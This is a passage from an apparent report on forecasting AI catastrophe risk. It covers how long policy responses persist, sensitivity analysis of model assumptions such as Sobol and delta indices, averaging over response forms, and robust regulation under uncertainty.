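If the average gap between incidents equals the response's half-life, the response averages 59 percent of full strength. If the gap is four times the half-life, the average falls to 27 percent. An effective response can also fade faster, because it prevents some of the incidents that would have renewed it.

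Under a ratchet, a new incident adds to a response that is already at full strength. If an incident in month 30 raises the share of hazard removed from 80 percent to 90 percent, the probability falls from 18.1 to 15.2 percent.

Hysteresis, in which a response switches off at a lower level of concern than the level that switched it on, can keep the response going as concern fades. If an incident in month 18 raises public concern to 1 on some scale, concern then halves every six months, and the response switches on at 0.5, a response without hysteresis would end around month 24.

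| Concern at which the response switches off | Month it ends | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no hysteresis) | 24 | 46.4% |
| 0.25 | 30 | 38.2% |
| 0.125 | 36 | 18.1% |

Each halving of the switch-off level adds six months of protection, and the last six months are worth the most.

### What crises leave behind

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that crises such as wars and the Great Depression permanently enlarged American government. Coyne, Hall and Owens (2025), in *Ratchet effect*, distinguish the scale of government activity from its scope, the range of things a government does. Both grow in a crisis and shrink only partly afterwards. In Higgs's account, this happens because new agencies and legal precedents outlive the emergency, and because people who have lived through it come to accept the wider powers.

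A ratchet in Higgs's sense requires government to stay larger than it would have been without the crisis, so growth alone does not prove it. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, note that the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, grew from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to 90,402 in 2023, but a steady trend could have produced the same growth.

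Tests on spending give the thesis limited support. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, studied US federal spending since 1800, which seems to ratchet upward at the Civil War, both world wars and the Depression. Holcombe could clearly identify only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression after allowing for war-related spending and the similarity of spending from one year to the next. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, studied Sweden and the United Kingdom from the early nineteenth century to 2006. They found some evidence of a ratchet in Britain after 1948, but spending grew fast in good times to produce it, and they concluded that ratchets are not a general cause of spending growth. Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2004) found a modest ratchet in OECD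 countries between 1975 and 1998. Spending rose as a share of GDP in recessions and fell back only partly in expansions, which added about 2 percent of GDP in the long run.

Government spending can also continue after a crisis but shift to a different purpose. American defence spending reached 43 percent of GDP in 1944, and federal transfers to households rose from 1.09 percent of GDP that year to 5.35 percent in 1946. *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2024) finds that defence cuts led to lasting increases in transfers, mainly when the economy was booming. An AI safety agency could likewise keep its budget after a scare but spend it on promoting the industry. Its budget would then look like a ratchet even though the agency no longer reduced the hazard.

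AI rules affect the scope of government more than its size, and the evidence on whether crises permanently widen that scope is mixed. O'Reilly and Powell's *War and the growth of government* (2015) found that wars between 1965 and 2010 permanently widened regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. Bjørnskov and Rode's *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (2019), which covered growth crises in 69 countries from 1975 to 2015, found some evidence that crisis policies become permanent, whatever the ideology of later governments. But Young and Bologna's *Crises and Government* (2016), which covered economic crises in 70 countries from 1966 to 2010, found mostly insignificant effects on size and scope. Inflation and currency crises even led to less regulation over the following ten years.

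The type of crisis may explain part of this disagreement. A war gives a government reasons to take control, whereas a currency crisis may discredit the controls it already has. An AI disaster could have either effect, depending partly on whether people blame the companies or the regulator that approved the model. Young and Bologna's result also raises the possibility that a crisis changes policy very little.

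Repeated crises probably strengthen a ratchet. Hall and Yonk describe work on US-China relations in which each country's expansion of government acts as a crisis for the other, leaving less opportunity for either to scale back. In AI policy, the same rivalry might preserve security controls while weakening any rule that slows development.

The pandemic left a pattern between decay and a full ratchet. According to the OECD's *General government expenditures*, public spending in member countries averaged 48.3 percent of GDP in 2020 and 42.6 percent in 2023, but was still above its 2019 level in most of them. A modeller can represent this with a floor, φ, the share of the response that never fades:

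r(t) = r_max × [φ + (1 - φ) × 2^(-(t - t0)/T)].

If half of the response is permanent, the probability of catastrophe on the illustrative path is 27.2 percent when the other half fades with a 12-month half-life and 31.2 percent when it fades with a six-month half-life. If the whole response fades, the probabilities are 35.3 and 42.1 percent.

### Sunset clauses and emergency powers

American emergency powers show that a sunset clause can be a weak guard against a ratchet. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including a banking emergency from 1933, according to Little's article for History.com. Congress ended them with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

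Presidents usually renewed them. In about 2019 the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, counted 62 emergencies declared since the Act, of which 34 were still in effect. Their average duration was 9.6 years. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a later total of 48 in force. The oldest was declared over Iran in November 1979 and has been renewed every year since. Congress voted in 2019 to end an emergency at the southern border, but the president vetoed the resolution.

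If the Brennan Center's average includes the emergencies still in force, the 62 emergencies have lasted a combined total of about 595 years, and 28 of them have ended. That is a termination rate of 4.7 percent a year, or a half-life of almost 15 years. On the illustrative path, a policy response with that half-life leaves a risk of about 20 percent, close to the 18.1 percent for a permanent response.

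This half-life doesn't carry over directly to AI law. A president can renew an emergency power with a signature, and the power can stay in force while officials hardly use it. Under an ordinary sunset clause, the legislature has to vote again to keep the law, possibly against lobbying by the companies it restricts. If a law that starts in month 18 expires in month 30, and legislators have an even chance of renewing it, the average risk is 28.2 percent.

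### Fading attention and lasting concern

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs proposed an *issue-attention cycle* with five stages. At first, few people notice the problem. The public then discovers it, becoming alarmed about it and enthusiastic about solving it. Next, people realise what a solution would cost, and then interest declines. Finally, the issue settles into a state of lower attention. Downs based the cycle on impressions of environmental politics and had no measurements.

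*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas that allowed a before-and-after comparison, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. Much of the later activity consisted of replacing organisations. In commerce, for instance, replacements rose from 38 percent of events in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s. These results fit a response that fades after its peak but stays above its original level, although a count of reorganisations does not measure how strict policy was, and a decade is far too coarse a unit for AI.

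Online attention fades much faster. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) reports that the use of hurricane hashtags at first halved every 1.3 days on average, and that a slower component of the decline had a median half-life of about 24 days. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) finds that views of Wikipedia pages also fall rapidly at first, then more slowly from 10 or 11 days after the peak, with a small revival around the first anniversary. A worse disaster doesn't necessarily hold attention for longer. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) finds that the rate at which attention to aircraft crashes declined did not depend on the number of deaths.

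If policy weakened as quickly as attention, halving in strength every 24 days, a response in month 18 would lower the probability of catastrophe only from 50 to 49.5 percent. But concern lasts longer than attention. Resources for the Future, a research institute, reviewed American polls on pollution from the 1960s and 1970s. The share of people who chose pollution as one of three priorities for government rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970. Pollution then largely disappeared from the problems people named unprompted. Yet when pollsters asked about air pollution directly, the share calling it "very serious" rose from 34 percent in 1973 to 66 percent in 1976, after Congress had passed strong environmental laws.

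When news coverage and web searches decline, a forecaster who uses them to measure pressure for AI rules will conclude that the pressure has gone, though it may only be dormant. Dormant concern won't necessarily produce a new law, but people may still defend an existing one if politicians try to repeal it.

### Two reversals in AI policy

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. If the response in the illustration starts in month 18 and ends 15 months later, the probability of catastrophe is 30.6 percent, because 30 percent of the hazard falls in the last three months.

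Some of what the order started outlasted its revocation. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test advanced models, lost its director within weeks. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Technical guidance written under the order stayed available, and California put the 10^26 threshold into law eight months after the revocation.

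Testers and standards remove little hazard on their own, since they can't stop a company from releasing a model. They probably help mainly by shortening the lag before the next rule. A modeller could therefore set the hazard reduction r close to zero after a revocation and give any later response a shorter lag L.

Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted longer, from September 2023 to February 2026, but the company could drop it without anyone else's consent. It kept its safeguards against misuse and its published risk reports, so a single persistence rule for the whole policy would have been wrong about either the pledge or the safeguards. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, loosening a rule before it had taken effect, and none of the half-lives covers that case.

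### Matching the rule to the response

A modeller can reasonably start by assuming that a *statute* is nearly permanent, because opponents need a new majority to repeal it. But a statute can become less effective while its text stays in force. A fixed computing threshold, for example, loses effect as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing. A modeller should therefore give the text a half-life of many years and its effectiveness a shorter one, unless the law includes a way to update its tests. If the law has a sunset clause, the model should also include a drop in the law's effect on the expiry date, weighted by the chance that legislators let it lapse.

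An *executive order* is better modelled as a response that stays at full strength but may end suddenly when the presidency changes hands. If the illustrative path began in December 2026, the next inauguration would fall in about month 25. Revoking the order then would leave a risk of about 45 percent, and an even chance of revocation would give an average risk of about 32 percent. A model with smooth decay would place much of the response's weakening in months when the order is safe from revocation.

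In a model, the effect of *company policies* should fade to a floor above zero. Pauses end quickly, but monitoring, containment and safeguards against misuse tend to stay. OpenAI, for example, kept frontier training off the live internet after its September pause ended. The floor should cover only these lasting measures, and the pause itself should have a half-life of weeks.

Judging by polls on pollution, *public concern* is better modelled as falling slowly to a level above where it started, then rising again after new incidents. Attention needs a separate half-life of days or weeks. It matters mostly for whether a new law passes. A bill that misses the period of high attention may have to wait for the next incident, but a law passed in time can remain in force after attention fades.

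## Sensitivity analysis of which assumptions dominate

A forecaster who models society's response to AI has to assume what form the response takes, what triggers it, how long it is delayed, how well it works and how long it lasts, and rarely has time to research all of these well. *Sensitivity analysis* estimates how much of the uncertainty in a model's result comes from each input, which helps the forecaster decide where better evidence would be most useful.

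The illustrative three-year hazard path provides a case small enough to work by hand. Suppose efficacy is either 0.4 or 0.8, the lag is either zero or 12 months, and the form is either the step at capability 0.5 or the saturating curve. The eight combinations give these probabilities of catastrophe:

| Efficacy | Lag | Step | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | 18.1% | 15.1% |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 33.7% | 21.3% |
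| 0.4 | None | 36.0% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 12 months | 42.4% | 37.3% |

### Why changing one input at a time misleads

The usual method is to pick a baseline and change one input at a time. With the prompt saturating response and an efficacy of 0.8 as the baseline, the remaining risk is 15.1 percent. Switching to a step response adds 3.0 percentage points, a one-year lag adds 6.2, and halving the efficacy adds 19.7, so efficacy seems to matter most and the form of the response least.

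If the baseline is instead the delayed step with the same efficacy, the risk is 33.7 percent. Removing the lag lowers it by 15.6 points, switching to the saturating form lowers it by 12.4, and halving the efficacy raises it by 8.7. Efficacy now has the smallest effect, although the model and its eight results are the same.

The method also misses interactions between assumptions. From the first baseline, the step alone adds 3.0 points and the lag alone adds 6.2, but together they add 18.6, about twice the sum of their separate effects.

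Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, use geometry to show the problem with changing one input at a time. If the ranges of three inputs form the sides of a cube and the baseline is at its centre, this method never reaches the corners, where all three inputs are extreme. Every point it tests lies within a sphere that touches the cube's faces and fills about half its volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. In an estimate of catastrophe, the corners include cases where the response is late, weak and badly timed.

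*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles on valuing flexibility in investment projects and found that most changed one input at a time. The method is appealing because the cause of any change in the result is obvious. It also works well if the inputs' effects add up, but in a hazard model they don't, because the lag determines how much danger is left for the response to remove and efficacy determines what fraction of that it removes.

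### First-order and total-effect indices

Global methods change all the inputs together. The most common ones calculate *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol′, which divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. Let Y be the output, X_i one input and X_~i all the others. The *first-order index* is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y).

Here E[Y | X_i] is the average output for a given value of X_i. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned X_i and nothing else. The *total-effect index* is

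T_i = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y),

the share that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned everything except X_i. It includes every interaction that involves X_i. When the inputs are independent, T_i is at least as large as S_i, and the gap between them measures the interactions.

In the eight cases, risk averages 22.05 percent when efficacy is 0.8 and 37.63 percent when it is 0.4. Each average is 7.79 points from the overall average, so efficacy alone contributes a variance of 7.79², or 60.6. Dividing this by the variance of all eight results, 89.9, gives efficacy a first-order index of about 67 percent.

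| Input | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 67% | 72% |
| Lag | 16% | 23% |
| Form | 8% | 13% |

The first-order indices add up to 92 percent, and interactions account for the other 8. The largest interaction is between lag and form, because a delay raises the risk much more when the policy response is a step. The total-effect indices add up to more than 100 percent because each interaction counts towards every input involved.

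Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, warns against ranking inputs by first-order indices when they sum to much less than 1. For example, the amounts of two chemical elements might each have little effect alone but a large effect through compounds that contain both.

The total-effect index also helps a modeller decide which inputs can safely be fixed at one value. If the modeller picks that value at random, the average squared error as a share of the variance is twice the index, which is 26 percent for form. A forecaster who always assumed a step would be right in half of the eight cases and too high by 1.2 to 12.4 points in the rest. Form is therefore not negligible here, even though it ranks last.

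Models with many inputs need random sampling. One of Sobol′'s methods runs the model twice, keeping one input the same and drawing new random values for all the others. Over many such pairs, the correlation between the two results equals that input's first-order index. This can take a great many runs, so for slow models *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) recommends an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of the model. In the paper's test, an emulator built from 1,000 runs gave about the same indices as two million runs of the model.

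### The ranking depends on the ranges

The 67 percent figure for efficacy assumes that efficacy varies between 0.4 and 0.8. Other plausible ranges change the ranking of the assumptions. The table gives first-order indices, with total-effect indices in brackets.

| Efficacy | Lag | Share due to efficacy | Share due to lag | Share due to form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or 0.8 | 0 or 12 months | 67% (72%) | 16% (23%) | 8% (13%) |
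| 0.7 or 0.8 | 0 or 12 months | 10% (10%) | 53% (63%) | 27% (37%) |
| 0.4 or 0.8 | 0 or 18 months | 26% (36%) | 41% (58%) | 14% (26%) |

A forecaster should therefore study the lag next if they already have good evidence about efficacy or think an 18-month lag is as likely as no lag.

The indices also depend on the probabilities assigned within a range. If the step is nine times as likely as the saturating form, instead of equally likely, the first-order index for form falls from 8 to 3 percent. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, developed a method that finds the small change in the assumed probabilities that would alter an index most, then recalculates the indices by reweighting the existing runs. Because it needs no new model runs, the check takes little enough computation to do routinely.

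A high index also doesn't mean an input is the best target for policy. If everyone knew that efficacy was 0.4, its index would be zero, but raising it to 0.8 would still halve the risk under a prompt step. The index ranks which inputs are worth learning about, but a government also needs to know which ones it can change and at what cost.

### Treating form as an input

The indices can be computed for form even though it has no numerical scale, because they require only an average result for each form. But each form has its own parameters, and their values affect form's index. A step needs a trigger, and the saturating curve needs a value for how quickly it rises. Most of the gap between the two forms came from the step's late trigger. Moving the trigger from 0.5 to 0.32 reduces form's total-effect index from 13 percent to less than 1 percent.

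A modeller can also vary the policy response's trigger and rate of rise, then calculate one index for the whole group. Sobol′ defined indices for groups as well as for single inputs. The group index gives the share of variance that would disappear if the forecaster learned the response's full shape.

Another option is to replace the list of forms with one adjustable formula. Portone, White and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, do this for physical models. In one example, they fit a straight line to data from a gentle curve. The fit gives wrong parameter values with little uncertainty, and its 95 percent intervals miss the data. When they add a term, c × x^α, with uncertain c and α, the intervals cover the data. Together, c and α represent uncertainty about the form, so their group sensitivity index measures how much that uncertainty affects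 the prediction.

For policy responses, the S-curve could serve the same purpose if the modeller varied its steepness and midpoint as a group. Portone and colleagues show that the group index doesn't depend on how the modeller writes the formula's parameters, and that the method needs no data to fit, which suits AI catastrophe. But the result covers only the shapes the formula can produce. Under an S-curve, the response never weakens as danger grows, so the analysis would leave out companies that abandon restraint when they fall too far behind on safety.

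### A climate study that varied the form

The fullest test of the assumed form of response is still the 2018 climate study by Beckage and colleagues. In their model, warming makes extreme heat more frequent. People notice when extreme events become more frequent than they are used to, and gradually forget past events. The events they remember determine how much risk they perceive. Their emissions then depend on this perceived risk, social norms and how much control they feel they have over their behaviour.

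In the 766,656 runs, temporary responses, such as turning down a thermostat, left warming by 2100 within about 0.1°C of the 4.9°C baseline under every form. With lasting responses, such as insulating a house or changing the law, warming ranged from 3.4 to 6.2°C. The range was widest under the logistic form (quick at first, then flat) and narrowest under the cubic form (weak at first, strong later). Form therefore mattered only when responses lasted, which fits the half-life results for AI policy.

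Beckage and colleagues ranked the settings with a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the runs into two groups with different average warming. The tree split first on social norms, then on whether responses lasted, and then, among lasting responses, on their form. The hottest group averaged 5.7°C and the coolest 3.8°C. Both had logistic reactions, lasting responses and a fairly strong sense of control, but social norms favoured higher emissions in the hottest group and lower emissions in the coolest.

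The logistic form can raise or lower warming, so much of its effect cancels in an average over all social norms. A first-order index would therefore probably understate how much form matters in this model, and a total-effect index would be more informative. The tree does not measure shares of variance, and it counts every combination of settings equally, however implausible.

The range due to human behaviour, 2.8°C, was close to the 3.5°C range due to uncertainty about how strongly the climate reacts to greenhouse gases. In a later review, *Incorporating human behaviour into Earth system modelling*, Beckage, Moore and Lacasse (2022) report that even small changes in how modellers formulate the same theory of behaviour can greatly change the results. They also argue that including behaviour can narrow a forecast's range, because people respond more when danger is high and less when it is low.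 For AI, this would happen only if people saw the danger before a catastrophe and had enough time to act.

### A variance analysis of AI takeoff

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies Sobol indices to the speed of AI takeoff. It models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. The model does not include a policy response function or a catastrophe.

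An explosion in this model requires two conditions. The first concerns efficiency, the research output that AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do:

growth of efficiency / growth of research input > 1.

The second concerns capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all:

k × s × g / ((1 - σ) × growth of research input) > 1.

Here g is the growth rate of METR's time horizon and s is the part of that growth due to better software. The parameter k describes how research work is spread across short and long tasks, and σ describes how easily one research task can substitute for another. Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli cautions that this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

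| Input | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency (log points a year) | 0.42 to 2.02 | 0.45 |
| Growth of research input (log points a year) | 0.64 to 1.15 | 0.11 |
| Spread of task lengths, k | 0.52 to 1.87 | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0 to 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth, s | 0.31 to 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Growth of the time horizon, g (log points a year) | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0.00 |
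| All inputs except efficiency growth, jointly | | 0.24 |

None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The other five inputs have a joint index of 0.24. Everything they don't explain together involves efficiency growth, so its total-effect index is 0.76.

Efficiency growth ranks first largely because existing estimates of it disagree so much, which is also why Tadepalli recommends measuring it better. In the first condition, doubling efficiency growth has the same effect as halving the growth of research input, but the range for efficiency growth is nearly fivefold, while the range for research input is less than twofold. The analysis is limited because some of the growth rates come from different periods. The model also leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which could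 slow or prevent an explosion.

An intelligence explosion would matter to policy because it would leave less time to respond. To include this, we can split each of the eight cases into two, one where AI takes 36 months to cross the capability scale and one where it takes 18, for a total of 16 cases. Each gain in capability carries the same danger at either speed.

| Input | First-order index | Total-effect index |
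|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 35% | 44% |
| Lag | 34% | 50% |
| Form | 7% | 11% |
| Speed of AI progress | 6% | 14% |

Takeoff speed ranks low because it changes the risk only when there is a lag. But adding speed to the analysis more than doubles the lag's total-effect index, from 23 to 50 percent, and moves lag ahead of efficacy. Uncertainty about takeoff speed therefore gives forecasters more reason to study how long governments take to act. The 16 cases leave out the productivity of safety research, the main unknown in Gan's simulations.

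### Correlated inputs

So far the inputs have been independent, but efficacy and lag may not be. A government with capable institutions might act both quickly and effectively. Suppose that each efficacy and each lag is still equally likely overall, but that 80 percent of strong responses are prompt and 80 percent of weak ones are late. In the original eight cases, the indices become:

| Measure | Efficacy | Lag | Form |
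|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 85% | 60% | 4% |
| Total-effect index | 35% | 11% | 6% |
| Shapley value | 59% | 35% | 5% |

The first-order indices now add up to almost 150 percent. Learning the lag removes 60 percent of the variance, mainly because it reveals a lot about efficacy. Once the forecaster knows the efficacy and the form, the lag accounts for only 11 percent of it.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, avoid this overlap. For each input, the modeller calculates how much variance it explains when added to every possible set of the other inputs, then takes a weighted average. As Francom and Nachtsheim explain, the values add up to the total variance even when inputs are correlated.

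The correlation could also be negative, if governments that act quickly write weaker rules. With the 80 percent figures reversed, the lag's first-order index falls to about 1 percent, because late responses are usually stronger and the effects of delay and strength nearly cancel. The lag's total-effect index is still 23 percent, so a forecaster who looked only at the first-order index would wrongly conclude that delay hardly matters.

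Correlation also creates a practical problem, since Kozlova and Yeomans note that the standard ways of estimating Sobol indices can't handle dependent inputs. Fitting a model to data can make its inputs dependent even if they started out independent. In a small model like the eight cases, the indices are easy to calculate directly from weighted averages.

### Results with two peaks

Variance measures how far results spread around their average, which is not very informative if they fall into two separate groups. In the earlier comparison, the average risk is about 34 percent with either a fixed 12-month lag or a sudden jump in policy, but the jump results in a risk of either 18 or 50 percent. Learning which kind of response to expect barely changes a forecaster's average estimate, so the first-order index for the form of response is almost zero despite the very different outcomes.

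The *delta index* avoids this problem by comparing whole distributions. It is

δ_i = ½ × E[∫ |p(y) - p(y | X_i)| dy],

where p(y) is the probability density of the result and p(y | X_i) is its density once X_i is known. The index is 0 if learning the input changes nothing and can be at most 1. In the example it is 0.5. The total-effect index also detects the difference, at 50 percent, provided that the modeller includes the timing of the jump as a separate input.

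Delta and Sobol indices can rank the same inputs differently. Francom and Nachtsheim compared them on a model of how materials behave under stress. Both indices ranked the same input first out of ten, but they swapped the second and third. The delta index stays the same whether a forecaster reports risk as a probability or as cumulative hazard, while Sobol indices can change. In the eight cases, the Sobol indices barely change, and are 68, 16 and 9 percent for cumulative hazard. Kozlova and Yeomans point out that the delta index is harder to interpret because it measures a distance between distributions rather than a share of variance.

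*Monte Carlo filtering* is simpler and suits decisions with a cut-off. The modeller sorts the runs into acceptable and unacceptable results, then checks which inputs differ most between the two groups. If the highest acceptable risk is 30 percent, three of the eight cases pass, all with an efficacy of 0.8. Of the five that fail, only the step with a 12-month lag has that efficacy. A policymaker with that limit would need a strong response that either took effect without delay or began well before AI reached half of the capability scale.

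## Averaging over response forms or choosing policies that hold up under all of them

Forecasters can use variance shares to decide which assumptions to study first, but they may never get the evidence to settle them. A government may have to choose an AI policy, and a forecaster may have to publish a number, before anyone knows whether the policy response will be a step, a line or a curve. They can average over these forms or look for a policy that gives acceptable results under all of them.

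### Averaging the probabilities

*Model averaging* gives each form a weight, which is the forecaster's probability that the form is right. The headline probability is then

P = w1 × P1 + w2 × P2 + w3 × P3,

where the weights add up to 1. In the illustrative model with a 12-month lag, equal weights on the step, linear and saturating results (33.7, 35.9 and 21.3 percent) give an average of 30.3 percent. The forecaster should also report the range, 21 to 36 percent, because three forms that all gave 30 percent would have nearly the same average and leave far less doubt.

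An estimate that averages over response forms has to average the probabilities of catastrophe, not the cumulative hazards, because the world will follow only one of the forms. In the earlier example of a law that comes either on time or too late, averaging the hazards would give a probability of 36 percent instead of 34.

Choosing how much weight to give each response form is hard because there are no past AI catastrophes to test the forms against. Even equal weights depend on how the forecaster lists the forms. If a step is one of three forms, it gets a third of the total weight, but listing early and late steps separately raises their combined share to half.

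Forecasters can improve the weights as events unfold. With a one-year lag, the saturating response removes 45 percent of the hazard by month 18, the linear response removes 13 percent, and the step response removes none. A forecaster who sees no rules in force by then can rule out both smooth forms and raise the estimate from 30.3 to 33.7 percent.

### A shorter lag or a stronger response

Suppose a government facing the 12-month lag can make only one improvement. It can cut the lag to six months, perhaps by hiring inspectors in advance, or raise efficacy from 0.8 to 0.95 with stricter rules. A policy's *regret* in a given case is how much worse it does than the best available policy for that case.

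| Form | No change | Lag of 6 months | Efficacy of 0.95 | Regret of the shorter lag | Regret of greater efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at capability 0.5 | 33.7% | 23.7% | 30.1% | 0 | 6.4 points |
| Linear | 35.9% | 29.9% | 32.8% | 0 | 2.9 points |
| Saturating | 21.3% | 17.4% | 14.3% | 3.1 points | 0 |
| Equal-weight average | 30.3% | 23.7% | 25.7% | | |

Which policy is better depends on the form of the response. Under the step response, half of the hazard comes before the rules take effect, and greater efficacy does not reduce that half. The saturating response starts early, so most of the remaining hazard is the fifth that even a full response does not remove. Greater efficacy reduces that fifth directly.

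If the response forms are weighted equally, the shorter lag gives an average risk of 23.7 percent and greater efficacy gives 25.7 percent. The shorter lag is also the better choice under *minimax regret*, the rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Its regret, meaning how much worse it does than the alternative, is at most 3.1 percentage points, while that of greater efficacy can reach 6.4. A government concerned only with the worst outcome would also choose the shorter lag, because its highest risk is 29.9 percent, compared with 32.8 percent for greater efficacy.

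A forecaster who is fairly confident in the saturating form should choose differently. If w is its weight and the other two forms share the rest equally, the policies tie when

3.1 × w = (6.4 + 2.9)/2 × (1 - w), so w = 0.60.

Greater efficacy gives the lower average risk when the weight is above about 60 percent. That threshold rises to 67 percent if all the remaining weight is on the step form, and falls to 48 percent if it is all on the linear form.

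### Searching for the cases where a policy fails

In *robust decision making*, analysts start with candidate policies, run each through many possible futures, and look for the conditions under which it does badly. The usual approach is to agree on a forecast first and then find the best policy for it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the method at the research institute RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They wanted near-term policies that would work across a vast range of futures, often by adapting as events unfold.

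The method is meant for *deep uncertainty*, in which people can list plausible possibilities but cannot rank them by likelihood. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, describes an early application to the question of whether governments should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax. Robalino and Lempert built a simulated economy and selected 1,611 plausible combinations of its settings. They then compared the regret of a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two, concentrating on the five settings that mattered most.

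Robalino and Lempert also mapped which policy was better as they varied the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy departs from the standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or large, so a reader could use the result without accepting anyone's exact probabilities.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends the same kind of test for frontier AI safety policies. Policies that depend on contested forecasts tend to fail, either because people cannot agree on the assumptions and nothing happens, or because they agree on a plan that breaks down when the future turns out differently.

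A search of this kind soon finds a weakness in choosing a shorter lag over greater efficacy. The table assumes that the step response has a trigger of 0.5. If the trigger is 0.2 instead, the result under the step is 11.3 percent with greater efficacy and 15.7 percent with the shorter lag. When this step replaces the original one, greater efficacy has both the lower average (19.5 percent against 21.0) and the smaller maximum regret (about 3 points against a little over 4). Under a step response, the two policies tie at a trigger of about 0.35. The government would therefore learn more from studying how early a response is likely to start than from debating whether to use averages or regret.

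An adaptive plan can do better than either fixed policy. Suppose the government works on efficacy first, then checks in month 18 how strong the response has been. If the response looks like the saturating curve, the government keeps working on efficacy. Otherwise, it gives up the extra efficacy and cuts the lag to six months. The risk is then 23.7 percent under the step form, 30.4 under the linear form and 14.3 under the saturating form. The average falls to 22.8 percent, and the maximum regret is only about half a percentage point.

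This plan assumes officials can recognise the response form by month 18 and immediately shorten the lag. A real government would probably have to prepare for both policies from the start, which would cost more.

### A quota for firms that learn in unknown ways

Regulators also do not know what companies will discover about the dangers of their own technology. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for the rule with the best guaranteed outcome despite this uncertainty.

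In their basic model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. A company raises the level of development, l, and cannot lower it again. It learns privately as it goes and chooses when to stop, while the regulator keeps its original belief. The model makes three assumptions about preferences:

- For any belief, the company and the regulator each have one best level of development, and their payoffs fall on either side of it.
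- Both want more development when they are more optimistic.
- With the same belief, the company wants at least as much development as the regulator, for example because it bears only part of the harm.

The regulator can tax the company according to the level it reaches, but not according to whether the technology is really harmful. A rule is *robust* in this model if its payoff under the worst possible learning process is at least as high as any other rule could guarantee. One such rule is a fixed tax, λ, with a hard quota, L:

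tax = λ if l is at or below L, and prohibitively high if l is above L.

Let U(l) and V(l) be the company's and the regulator's expected payoffs at level l under their starting belief, before any tax. The regulator sets the quota L at the level l that maximises U(l) - U(0) + V(l), and sets λ equal to U(L) - U(0), the company's expected gain from developing the technology up to the quota.

The proof begins with a company that learns nothing. This is one of the possible learning processes, so no rule can guarantee the regulator more than the most it could get in that case, and the quota achieves this maximum. A company that does learn may stop early, but because the tax is the same at every level below the quota, it stops only when it has become pessimistic about the technology. The regulator is more cautious, so it would also want to stop if it had the same information. Learning therefore never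 leaves the regulator worse off under this rule, and the worst case is a company that learns nothing.

Without a quota, a little learning can be worse than none. Suppose the technology has a 50 percent chance of being safe. The company will proceed if it is at least 60 percent confident of safety, and the regulator would require 80 percent. With no further information, the company stops. Now suppose it runs a test that detects a third of harmful technologies and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the company's confidence rises to

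0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 60 percent,

and it goes ahead. The chance that it develops a harmful technology rises from zero to 33 percent.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call this *weak optimism* and show that it is the worst case for a wide class of rules without a hard limit. It is plausible for technologies whose dangers are rare and extreme, because each year without a disaster makes developers a little more confident. In one of their examples, the worst-case loss stays bounded when the regulator's coefficient of risk aversion is 2 and the company's is 1.6. If the company's is 1.4, the loss grows without bound as the technology advances.

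### Limits that adapt

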